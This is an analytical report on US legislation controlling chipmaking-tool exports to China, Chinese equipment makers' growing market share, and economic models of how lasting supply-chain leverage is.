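The most important omission from the House text is cryogenic etch tools, which chill the wafer to cut very deep holes. Makers of 3D NAND value them, and Lam and Tokyo Electron are the leading suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed the blanket ban on these tools, and TrendForce reports that equipment suppliers had opposed the original restrictions. Without that ban, the House text mostly adds allied participation for tools other than lithography, since the United States already controls much of what the text names.

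Both versions could still cover many more tools than they list, because both require officials to review the market and add every tool that China can't make well enough for itself. The Senate bill sets a strict test for this. A tool would escape control only if Chinese suppliers could meet 75% of the demand from China and the other countries of concern, and if advanced chipmakers elsewhere were at least as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's.

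Hardly any Chinese tool would pass the Senate bill's test. Even in dry etch, where Chinese suppliers are strong, they had about 11% of world sales in 2024. Mainland China accounts for roughly a third of world demand for chipmaking equipment, so if Chinese suppliers sold all their etchers there, they met about a third of Chinese demand. On a literal reading, the Senate bill would ban most foreign deposition, etch and inspection tools from China, including tools for ordinary 28 nm chips. The House text has a looser test of "high volume" and comparable capability and lets officials interpret it, so its effect would depend on who was in office.

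Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory plants. Both also cover Chinese toolmakers, which would lose access to the allied components that many of them depend on. The Senate bill names Hua Hong and Huawei as well. The House text covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only at facilities that American rules already restrict, and it covers any other Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. That brings back the problem of identifying which fabs make advanced chips.

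### Servicing under the bill

The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, software updates, training and advice, whether in person or remote. Under the Senate version, officials would refuse licenses for any of these services at covered fabs. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the revised bill drops this policy but keeps the license requirement.

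The House text is less clear. One clause requires officials to certify that they will presume against licenses for exports to covered fabs, and the next requires them to certify that they will review servicing "under the same standard." Depending on how strict an administration is, it could read that as a near-ban or approve almost everything.

ChinaTalk doubts that even a ban would stop the fabs quickly. Some experts expect the tools to fail within a year, but most of the field engineers at ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese offices are local hires who could go to work for the fabs directly. The fabs would have more trouble replacing parts than engineers. ChinaTalk's doubt seems right for etch and deposition, given how the advanced fabs coped after American engineers left in 2022, though losing allied servicing as well would be harder to cope with.

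Congress may not need a new law to respond to continued servicing. Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that existing American rules already offer a way to do so. The House text mentions one of these rules, General Prohibition 10, which forbids people from servicing an item they know was exported illegally. That could cover a tool diverted to a banned fab, but it would be much less useful against a tool that a Japanese company sold legally in 2021.

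### The allies' objections

Most of the public opposition has come from Europe. The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June 2026, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. In November its prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade chief, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed."

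China provides about 20% of ASML's sales, and J.P. Morgan estimates that the proposed controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure to comply. Japan's objections are less well documented than the Dutch ones, but its industry has as much reason to object. Tokyo Electron would lose sales and servicing income in etch, deposition and cleaning, where Chinese competitors are already growing. The bill no longer covers cryogenic etch, one of the company's most promising products.

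American pressure on allies has failed before. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk, which recounts the episode, argues that the MATCH Act would meet less resistance because Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, they have already accepted some American jurisdiction over their tools, and the dispute threatens companies' income rather than national energy supplies. These are fair points, but if an ally refused, the United States would have to decide whether to cut ASML or Tokyo Electron off from American parts, even though American chipmakers need both companies' machines. The threat of a cutoff is therefore more believable as a way to get allies to negotiate than as something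 Washington would carry out in full.

### The defense bill

The MATCH Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate leaders would add it and two bills on AI chips to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the plan and warned against "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes his endorsement as the last approval that the leaders of both chambers needed to include all three bills.

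Congress aims to vote before its holiday recess and has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law in some form. A 150-day deadline for the allies would then fall around late May or June 2027. Until then, Chinese fabs could buy whatever Japanese and Dutch firms could still sell them, and they have stockpiled after similar warnings.

A statute would also be harder to bargain away than a letter. The administration traded away the software controls and the subsidiaries rule within weeks of imposing them, but under the MATCH Act it could not lift the core tool controls without going back to Congress. ChinaTalk sees this as an advantage for American negotiators, who could tell their Chinese counterparts that they have no power to lift the controls. The statute would also make the controls a more credible long-term policy for Japan and the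 Netherlands to join. The drawback is that the president could no longer offer to lift them in exchange for Chinese concessions, though the freedom to grant servicing licenses would leave some room for a deal.

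## Chinese toolmakers and how much they have replaced

How much a ban on foreign tools would hurt Chinese fabs depends on what they can buy at home. Published estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share in 2025 range from about a tenth to more than a third, mostly because they measure different things.

### Naura and AMEC

Naura, based in Beijing, is China's largest maker of chipmaking tools. It was formed in a 2016 merger of two state-backed companies and sells etchers, PVD and CVD tools, furnaces and cleaning machines. By mid-2025 it had delivered its 1,000th vertical furnace and 1,000th PVD tool, according to DIGITIMES. Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026) puts Naura's 2025 revenue at 39.35 billion yuan (about $5.9 billion at late-2026 exchange rates), up 31% from 2024. Its revenue in 2020 was 6.05 billion yuan.

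Naura spent 7.28 billion yuan, or about $1.1 billion, on research in 2025, while KLA is spending about $1.6 billion a year on a much narrower range of products. Chinese engineers cost less, so the gap in research effort is smaller than the gap in spending, but Naura is still trying to catch up with several larger companies at once.

Naura's customers include SMIC and the Chinese memory makers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Naura was testing etchers on SMIC's 7 nm line, soon after putting some into use at 14 nm. According to the report, it was also supplying etchers for memory chips with more than 300 layers and had developed electrostatic chucks to replace worn ones in Lam Research machines that Lam could no longer service. Those replacement chucks help explain how Chinese fabs have kept their American etchers running.

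AMEC is smaller and more specialized, with most of its revenue coming from etchers. Yin Zhiyao founded it in Shanghai in 2004 after a career at American toolmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* gives its 2025 revenue as 12.4 billion yuan ($1.9 billion), up 37%. In the first half of that year, AMEC's research spending equaled 30% of its revenue, according to Quartr's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (688012) Q2 2025 earnings summary*. The company wants to cover 50% to 60% of the market for high-end tools within five to ten years.

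AMEC plans to offer more than 100 types of high-end tool by about 2031, according to TechNode. TrendForce counts 54 so far. AMEC is still mainly an etch and deposition company, with 50 types of etcher and thin-film tool and about four for metrology, inspection, polishing and wet processing combined.

In December 2024, the US Commerce Department added 140 entries to the Entity List, including Naura but not AMEC. The Pentagon had put AMEC on a separate list of Chinese military companies in January 2024 but removed it before the end of the year.

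### Four smaller firms

Piotech, in Shenyang, makes deposition tools, mainly for CVD. CSET found that Piotech gained about four percentage points of the world CVD market between 2019 and 2024, nearly all of it in the last two years.

Hwatsing makes polishing machines. It grew out of research that began at Tsinghua University in 2000, and the university's holding company and the Tianjin city government set it up in 2013. Chinese firms' share of the world polishing market rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, and Hwatsing accounted for nearly all of that.

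ACM Research is an American-listed company that does most of its business through a subsidiary in Shanghai. It sells cleaning and plating machines and had revenue of $901 million in 2025.

SiCarrier is the hardest to assess because it publishes little about which of its tools are running in fabs, though its reported work on Huali's 7 nm process suggests that some are. The Shenzhen city government backs it, and it works closely with Huawei. It appeared only in 2021, and by 2025 it was showing about 30 tools at a trade fair, including ones for deposition, etch and measurement. It also holds a patent on a form of quadruple patterning. The Commerce Department added all four firms to the Entity List in December 2024, in ACM's case through its Shanghai subsidiary.

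### Money, quotas and shared development

The main source of state money is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. Most of its investment in toolmakers came from its second phase, according to CSET. A third phase began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($49 billion), and people in the Chinese industry expect equipment to remain a priority. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding for the whole Chinese chip industry since 2014. Long-term funding helps toolmakers because a new tool earns little during its long qualification.

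According to Reuters, Chinese officials have told chipmakers that at least half the equipment for any new capacity must be Chinese, though the government has not published this rule. A quota can make fabs take a risk on unproven machines, which financial incentives can't. Companies seeking approval to build or expand a fab must show through their purchasing tenders that they will meet the threshold, and officials usually reject applications that fall short. Officials allow exceptions when supply is tight. They also relax the requirement for advanced production lines, because Chinese firms can't yet supply everything those lines need. One person told Reuters that officials eventually want fabs to use only domestic equipment. For older processes, TrendForce reports a goal of 70% domestic equipment by 2027.

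Fabs also help develop the tools. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and hardly gave Chinese suppliers a chance, but that this changed after the export restrictions of 2023. Hwatsing says in its annual report that SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT use its machines and that this helps its research.

YMTC is gathering suppliers around its fabs in Wuhan. Seventeen chip companies have signed projects there worth more than 6 billion yuan, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026). AMEC is setting up a regional research headquarters in the same district. Foreign toolmakers have long refined their tools through trial and correction with leading fabs. Being close to YMTC should speed up that process for its suppliers, since an engineer can see a failed wafer the same day.

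### What the percentages measure

The lowest figures for Chinese toolmakers are their shares of world sales. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), a CSET analysis, puts Chinese firms' share of the world market in 2025 at 12.6% for polishing tools, 10.2% for etch and cleaning, 9.8% for deposition and 0.2% for lithography. These markets include purchases by companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which buy little from Chinese toolmakers. Mainland China accounts for only about a third of world demand, so Chinese firms would have only about a third of world sales even if they supplied every tool bought there and exported none.

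Chinese toolmakers have a larger share of Chinese fabs' spending than of the world market. The research firm MIR puts their share of that spending at 21% in 2025 for wafer-processing tools, and the Chinese firm JW Insights puts it at about 23%. This is compatible with their world share, since China is a third of the world market and 21% of a third is 7%. That is plausible as an average across all tools, given that Chinese firms sell almost no lithography tools.

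JW Insights also reports that Chinese firms made 35% of the tools installed in Chinese fabs (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). The 35% is a share of machines, while the 23% is a share of spending. If both are right, the average Chinese machine costs about 55% as much as the average foreign one. That is believable because the foreign machines include lithography scanners that cost tens of millions of dollars each, and Chinese firms often compete on price.

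The same arithmetic affects the 50% rule. At that price ratio, a fab in which half the machines are Chinese has spent only about 36% of its equipment budget on them. Reports of the rule don't make clear whether officials measure the share by number of machines or by spending.

It is also unclear whether the 35% describes all the tools in Chinese fabs or only those installed in 2025. 이 describes it as covering tools already in the fabs. But *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives a figure of only 25% for a year earlier, and an installed base can hardly change that fast. Suppose Chinese fabs had 1,000 tools at the end of 2024, 250 of them Chinese, and added 150 in 2025. The Chinese share would reach 35%, or 400 out of 1,150, only if all 150 new tools were Chinese. Since fabs were still spending more than three-quarters of their money on foreign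 tools, the 35% more likely covers machines installed during the year.

Figures for individual fabs support this reading. Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* puts the Chinese share of tools at 22% and 18% at two SMIC fabs in 2025, and at about 20% at Hua Hong and CXMT. The Chinese share of the whole installed base is therefore probably closer to 20% or 25% than to 35%. That share is the relevant figure for a government considering withholding parts and servicing. The share of new purchases better indicates how much a ban on new tools would slow expansion.

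CSET's data have other limits. They are based on revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights, which adds public information and its own modeling. The data leave out in-house tools, so they may miss some equipment if Huawei's network of companies supplies its own fabs. They also don't record where each sale took place. CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation and can't show whether a company has a particular technical ability.

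Chinese firms' share of world sales also depends on how fast other countries are buying, so it can be a misleading guide to whether they are replacing more foreign tools in China. In 2025, Chinese firms lost world share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools. Yet MIR finds that they supplied 36% of China's purchases of such tools that year, up from 19% in 2021. Demand from AI chipmakers outside China may account for the difference. If foreign fabs keep expanding faster than Chinese ones, the world share of Chinese wafer-processing tools could fall too, even as they replace more foreign tools in China.

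### The trend by type of tool

The table compares world sales with purchases in China. The world figures come from CSET. The China figures for etch, cleaning and all tools come from MIR, as reported in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), and those for deposition and metrology come from Yole Group.

| Tool | Chinese share of world sales, earlier | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2021 | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
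|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 1.5% (2022) | 12.6% | – | – |
| Etch | Under 3% with cleaning (2019) | 10.2% with cleaning | 10% | 37% |
| Cleaning | See etch | See etch | 23% | 30% |
| Deposition | 2% (2019) | 9.8% | – | Over 30% |
| Metrology and inspection | – | – | – | About 12% |
| Lithography | – | 0.2% | – | – |
| All wafer-processing tools | – | – | 10% | 21% |

Chinese toolmakers' market share has grown the most in etch. Naura and AMEC each had about 5% of the world dry etch market in 2024, up four to five percentage points in five years. The Chinese share in cleaning started higher and has grown more slowly, though analysts cited by Reuters put China's self-sufficiency in photoresist removal and cleaning together at roughly 50%.

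Chinese firms made their largest gain in world share in 2025 in ion implanters, 2.8 percentage points, after losing share in them over the previous five years. The Chinese industry association still puts the domestic share below 25% for implanters, and for metrology and inspection tools as well.

Chinese firms' 0.2% of world lithography sales would be less than 1% of Chinese spending on these machines, even if they sold every one at home. Tom's Hardware gives them a domestic share of about 18%, which therefore can't be a share of spending. It could be a count of machines that includes simple ones for old chips, or a mistake. Their position may improve, since a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun making immersion scanners, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*.

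### Whose sales they took

SEMI valued the Chinese equipment market at $49.3 billion in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. Naura and AMEC grew by more than 30%, so other suppliers must have sold less in total.

Japanese equipment companies were among those that lost sales. The five largest sold 12% less to China in the year to March 2026, their first such fall, according to Nikkei figures that 芯智讯 reports. Sales to China by the three that make wafer-processing tools fell 20%. China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue dropped from a peak of 50% in 2024 to 27% in early 2026. Part of that drop probably reflects the end of stockpiling, and part reflects growth in the company's sales elsewhere.

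American firms have held up better, despite facing stricter rules. Lam Research got 34% of its revenue from China in the first quarter of 2026, or about $2 billion, which is more than AMEC's revenue for the whole of 2025. Applied Materials' Chinese sales also grew. Chinese fabs still buy many American tools when the law allows it, which they would have little reason to do if domestic tools were as good.

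Japan is more exposed because it is strong in cleaning, furnaces and etch, where Chinese tools have improved most. Japan's leverage from these tools is therefore probably shrinking faster than the leverage the United States gets from KLA's inspection tools.

### Growth with thinner margins

Company accounts for the first half of 2026 show that Chinese toolmakers are growing but struggling to increase their profits. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) examined ten listed toolmakers and found that nine increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1%. Gross margins, the share of revenue left after production costs, mostly did not improve. The two largest jumps in profit came largely from items unrelated to selling equipment. Naura's revenue rose 25%, but its profit grew more slowly because it spent more on research and sales and its gross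 margin fell, according to *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth* (Li, 2026).

Gross margins had already fallen in 2025, from 42.9% to 40.1% at Naura, to 39.2% at AMEC and to 44.4% at ACM. Applied Materials and Lam have gross margins of nearly 50%.

Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, blames the low margins on Chinese firms undercutting one another at fabs that foreign suppliers used to serve. If he is right, much of the growth comes from similar tools for fairly easy steps. Naura instead cites the cost of testing new products and upgrading components. Piotech, whose profit fell 27% in the first half of 2025, likewise cited new products that customers were still trying out. If the companies are right, margins are low because they are moving into harder steps. Both explanations are probably true, but only the second would worry foreign suppliers of advanced tools.

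There is good evidence of a price war among Chinese toolmakers. *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (Yicai Global, 2026) cites Wang Zhiyue, head of the Chinese equipment makers' association, who said that about ten Chinese firms are developing lithography machines. He said other types of tool often have more than ten or even 20 developers. Most offer much the same technology, though wafer-processing tools overlap less than packaging tools because they cost much more to develop.

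Having so many toolmakers hurts customers as well as profits. A fab that needs 18 to 24 months to qualify one etcher can't qualify etchers from 20 suppliers, and each supplier gets less production data than it would if there were fewer of them.

Mergers have started. Naura took control of Kingsemi, a maker of coater/developers, in 2025, and in October 2026 it began buying all of Beijing Nuohe Jianwei. AMEC bought a controlling stake in Hangzhou Sizone, which makes polishing tools. Wang expects the difficult period to last three to five years and the top three firms in each category to come out well ahead. If that happens, foreign toolmakers will face fewer but better-funded Chinese rivals.

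Hsiao concludes that the industry has largely settled whether China can build its own tools. That seems right for older chips but too generous for atomic layer deposition and defect inspection.

### YMTC's new fabs

YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, is the most ambitious buyer of Chinese tools. In 2024 it was already moving work to AMEC, Naura and Piotech, though it still relied on ASML and Lam for key machines, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024). Its progress since then shows up mostly in the new buildings. 임 (2026), in *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격*, gives these shares:

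| YMTC fab | Status in late 2026 | Share of Chinese tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Running at 98% of capacity, about 200,000 wafers a month | About 20% |
| 3 | Due to start by the end of the year; 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 | Over 50% |
| 4 | Construction planned for 2027 | 60% to 70% (goal) |

New fabs can adopt Chinese tools more easily because engineers can design the process around them from the start. In a running fab, replacing a working machine costs money and puts yield at risk. *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* (Tom's Hardware) describes the fab as the first leading-edge memory plant built to meet the government's 50% rule. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the fab's Chinese machines include critical ones for stacking layers vertically. Stacking depends on difficult deposition and deep etching, so meeting the threshold with these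 machines is more impressive than meeting it with cleaning machines.

The 70% share is still only a goal. YMTC has held preliminary talks with suppliers but placed no formal orders, and it depends on foreign firms for lithography and inspection tools, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026), which relays a later Reuters report. Those tools are among the most expensive, so the remaining 30% or 40% of machines could take more than half the budget.

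YMTC's commercial success is not yet proof that Chinese tools work well. In the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 14% of the world's flash memory, third behind Samsung and SK Hynix, but those chips came from fabs 1 and 2, where roughly 80% of the tools are foreign. Fab 3 will be the first test, and its yields in 2027 will be far more informative than its share of Chinese tools. 임 reports that some in the industry doubt that buying more Chinese equipment will quickly close the technology gap, since chips with many layers need precise tools and stable yields.

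The older fabs will also keep YMTC dependent on foreign parts for a long time. If wafer capacity is a rough guide to the number of tools, Chinese tools will make up about 26% of the company's total when fab 3 reaches 50,000 wafers a month, and about 39% if fabs 3 and 4 both reach their planned 100,000.

Foreign chipmakers would be better judges of quality, because no Chinese quota influences their choice. *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) reports that the two companies are gradually replacing the Chinese tools they have with machines from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. They are doing so because American rules may tighten. Both need American licenses every year to bring US tools into their Chinese plants, so they have good reason not to annoy Washington. Their withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how well the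 Chinese machines perform, but it deprives Chinese toolmakers of two of the most demanding customers they could have had.

### Older chips first, AI chips later

Most of the gains so far are probably in tools for older chips. CSIS agrees, noting that Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production. CSET's breakdown of deposition also fits, since the gains were smaller in tools that are harder to make. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms gained 13 percentage points in deposition tools for devices other than integrated circuits, eight to nine in furnaces and PVD, six in CVD and none in atomic layer deposition.

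Chinese tools are reaching more advanced nodes, however. Naura's etchers went from mass production at 28 nm to use at 14 nm and tests at 7 nm within a few years. If the 7 nm tests began in late 2025 and take the usual 18 to 24 months, the etchers could qualify for SMIC's AI chip line in the second half of 2027. A worldwide equipment shortage, which 이 cites as another reason for Chinese firms to buy domestic tools, may encourage fabs to hurry.

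Chinese tools could help expand advanced chip production even if they replaced only some foreign ones. Suppose a 7 nm line has 100 foreign etchers and can't buy any more. If Chinese machines can do 60% of the etching, the foreign ones only have to do the other 40%, and the line can grow to two and a half times its size. The Chinese machines need only be good enough for the easier steps, even if they don't match Lam's best. Replacing foreign tools at older fabs can also help, because a company could move the freed tools, legally or not, to an advanced line.

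The scarcest tool limits how much a production line can grow. If Chinese suppliers can supply tools for 60% of the etching but none of the atomic layer deposition, output stops growing when the foreign deposition tools reach capacity, and the extra etchers sit idle. For AI chips, a national average of 21% or 35% matters much less than the rate for the one or two tools that Chinese firms are worst at making.

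## What makes supply leverage last

A chokepoint gives a supplier country leverage only while losing the input would hurt the buyer. Chinese firms have already made some foreign tools much easier to do without, but not others. Theories of trade and coercion help explain why the ease of replacing a tool matters so much, and a simple formula estimates the leverage a supplier country loses when a rival enters the market or an ally doesn't join its restrictions.

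### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the classic account, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), partly to explain how Nazi Germany gained influence over southeastern Europe. By the late 1930s Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for one or two percent of Germany's. Germany could therefore threaten to stop trading, since it would lose little by doing so. Hirschman argued that the strength of such a threat depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful its adjustment would be, and how much political influence the people who profit from the trade have there.

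American leverage over Chinese fabs is less one-sided than Germany's was over Bulgaria, since China buys about a third of the world's chipmaking tools. Hirschman's point about domestic politics also applies, because Chinese fabs long preferred foreign tools and so had reason to resist pressure to buy Chinese ones. Each fab that qualifies a domestic etcher has less to lose from a break with the United States.

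The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observed that global networks, such as those for bank payments and internet traffic, tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or shut others out. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) asks whether American controls on China will be as potent as this theory suggests. The article is about the lessons of CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

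One reason to doubt that leverage over chipmaking tools will last is that a challenger can win customers one at a time. A Chinese etcher is useful to the first fab that qualifies it, even if no other fab ever buys one. A new payment network is nearly worthless at first, because its usefulness depends on other people being on it. Chipmaking tools are, however, harder to build than payment systems.

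*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models what happens when buyers anticipate threats to cut off their supply. A dominant country can demand concessions worth up to what its target would lose in a cut-off. Governments that expect such demands fund domestic alternatives, even inefficient ones. Each government does this to protect itself, but together they fragment the world market more than any of them would like. The economists also find that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply.

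### A formula for the cost of a cut-off

In a standard economic model of imperfect substitutes, the substitution elasticity, s, measures how readily a fab switches between suppliers of etchers. If s is 3 and one supplier's price rises by 10% relative to a second supplier's, the fab's purchases from the first fall by about 25% relative to its purchases from the second.

Let P be the cost of a given amount of etching with the best mix of tools. In the model,

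P^(1−s) = a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s) + …

where each p is a supplier's price and each a reflects how well its tools suit the fab. Each term's fraction of the total equals that supplier's share of the fab's spending. If suppliers with a combined share w withdraw, their terms disappear and the total falls to (1 − w) times its old value. Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−s) gives

new cost ÷ old cost = (1 − w)^(−1/(s−1))

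The formula works only if s is greater than 1. At lower values, the fab can't replace the lost tools at any price.

| Share of spending withdrawn | Cost multiplied by, if s = 1.5 | If s = 3 | If s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 16 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 400 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 |

The cost depends on the share that remains. When s is 3, halving that share raises the cost by 41%, whether it falls from 50% to 25% or from 10% to 5%. The last few points of remaining share therefore matter most. If a rival has 1% of the market, losing every other supplier raises the cost to 10 times its old level. If the rival has 10%, the cost rises to 3.2 times its old level, and if it has 19%, to about 2.3 times.

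For the same reason, a cut-off does much less damage if an ally stays out. American firms had 59% of world dry etch sales in 2024 and Japanese firms had 29%. If Chinese fabs bought in those proportions and s were 3, an American cut-off alone would raise their costs by 56%. If Japan joined, the increase would more than triple, to 189%, even though Japan's share is about half the American one.

Allied toolmakers gained from the gap between American and allied export controls. According to McGuire, between 2022 and 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese organizations that American firms could not freely sell to. Their total revenue from China grew by only 50%.

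Chinese suppliers reduce leverage even when every ally joins. Their share of Chinese fabs' spending on etch tools rose from about 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025. With s at 3, losing all foreign etch tools would have raised costs to 3.2 times their previous level in 2021, but to only 1.6 times in 2025. These averages understate leverage over the hardest steps. If no Chinese tool can do a particular etch, the foreign share for that step is 100%, and the formula puts no upper limit on the cost.

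### How time changes the answer

Nobody has published a good estimate of s for chipmaking tools, and it surely changes over time. A fab takes so long to qualify a new etcher that it can hardly substitute at all in the first year. The costs in the column for s = 1.5 are absurdly high, which in practice would mean that the fab can't expand. After several years, engineers have adapted their recipes and other toolmakers have built more capacity, so the columns for 3 or 5 become more realistic. The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell the fab as much as it wants at their old prices, and they would need time to be able to do that.

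Supply leverage lasts only if substitution takes longer than the buyer's stockpile does to run out. A fab with two years' worth of uninstalled tools that needs two years to qualify replacements may never face the shortage that made the threat look strong. A surprise cut-off helps the supplier country by leaving less time to stockpile, but China has been preparing for further restrictions for years.

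The effect of a cut-off also depends on how much of the buyer's spending goes on the input. If etching accounts for 5% of the cost of making a chip and a cut-off multiplies the cost of etching by 3.2, the chip becomes only 11% more expensive. A government that wants the chip for security reasons will pay that. Raising costs gives little leverage over such a buyer unless the increase is very large or the remaining suppliers can't make enough tools.

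### Threatening a cut-off and using one

A supplier country can win a concession by threatening to cut off a buyer, then use the same threat again later. Once it actually cuts off supply, the buyer starts to adjust and the supplier's leverage shrinks.

Suppose losing a type of tool would cost China $10 billion in the first year and $2 billion less each year after that as domestic suppliers catch up, for a total of $30 billion over five years. A believable threat to stop sales could win any concession that costs China less than $30 billion, provided China believes the supplier would keep selling afterwards. If the supplier carries out the threat, China will have borne $18 billion of the cost after two years. An offer to resume sales would then be worth at most $12 billion, and probably less, because Chinese fabs will have committed to other tools.

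A government may still want to cut off sales if its aim is to slow the buyer down, as it is with most American tool controls. These controls don't set conditions China could meet to get the tools back, so they should be judged by how much delay they cause, not by how many concessions China makes.

Threatening to cut off supplies can also push the target to replace its suppliers. In April 2018, the United States banned sales to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which soon had to stop its main operations. Washington lifted the ban within three months, after ZTE agreed to pay a large fine and replace its leadership. The ban clearly succeeded as leverage, but Gregory Allen, in CSIS's 2024 study of the toolmakers, describes it as a turning point for China's leaders. In May 2018, Tencent chairman Pony Ma said that even the most advanced mobile payments were no use without chips and operating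 systems. YMTC began working to replace its American suppliers in 2019.

Switching between threats and denial can bring the disadvantages of both. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the American record on AI chips the "worst of both worlds," because supply-chain partners can't tell what the policy will be in a year or two. The same problem affects tools. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between trading controls away and enforcing them firmly, and expects something in between. Allen argued in 2024 that half measures give China nearly all of the incentive to find substitutes while denying it comparatively little.

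### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Much of the American debate is about whether the controls have made China self-sufficient sooner. Reinsch and two co-authors argue that they have, because unilateral controls convinced Chinese fabs that American suppliers were unreliable and the fabs began replacing them. They don't oppose all controls, and they want the United States to offer allies incentives to join multilateral ones. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers, funded their report.

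Allen defends the controls, as does McGuire, who is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. Allen traces China's ambitions to a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points to a 2014 national policy for the chip industry. A 2015 technical roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes by 2025.

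These dates show that China wanted its own tools long before the main controls, but they don't show that its fabs were willing to buy them. American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, written in early 2024, calls the 2015 targets wildly unrealistic and finds that Chinese chip companies largely ignored them. By this account, most firms wanted the best tools they could get, and that changed only in 2023. SMIC's late turn to Chinese tools fits this account. YMTC's change of course in 2019 fits less well, but fear of American controls drove that too.

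Allen answers that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own. This is a good argument about the government's goals, but a chip factory has to sell what it makes, so it has good commercial reasons to avoid a tool that lowers its yield. The controls changed those reasons, even if they didn't affect the government's plans.

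According to McGuire, Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, to 3.2%, so it was growing before the October 2022 rules could have had much effect. But some of the largest jumps came soon after new controls. Their share jumped in polishing tools in 2023 and in ion implanters in 2025, the year after Washington added some implanters to its control list.

Naura's revenue, however, shows no sign of a sudden acceleration. It grew by an average of about 45% a year between 2020 and 2025, but by only 31% in 2025, after the controls had tightened several times. Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so this doesn't show that the controls held Naura back. Allen found a similar slowdown in Chinese toolmakers' research spending after 2021. In atomic layer deposition, Chinese firms had gained no share by 2024 despite strong reasons to try.

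How hard a tool is to make seems to explain more of the pattern than how strictly foreign governments control it. Allen cites a 2024 review in which Bernstein Research reached much the same conclusion. Bernstein expected China to beat the targets it set in 2015 for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment.

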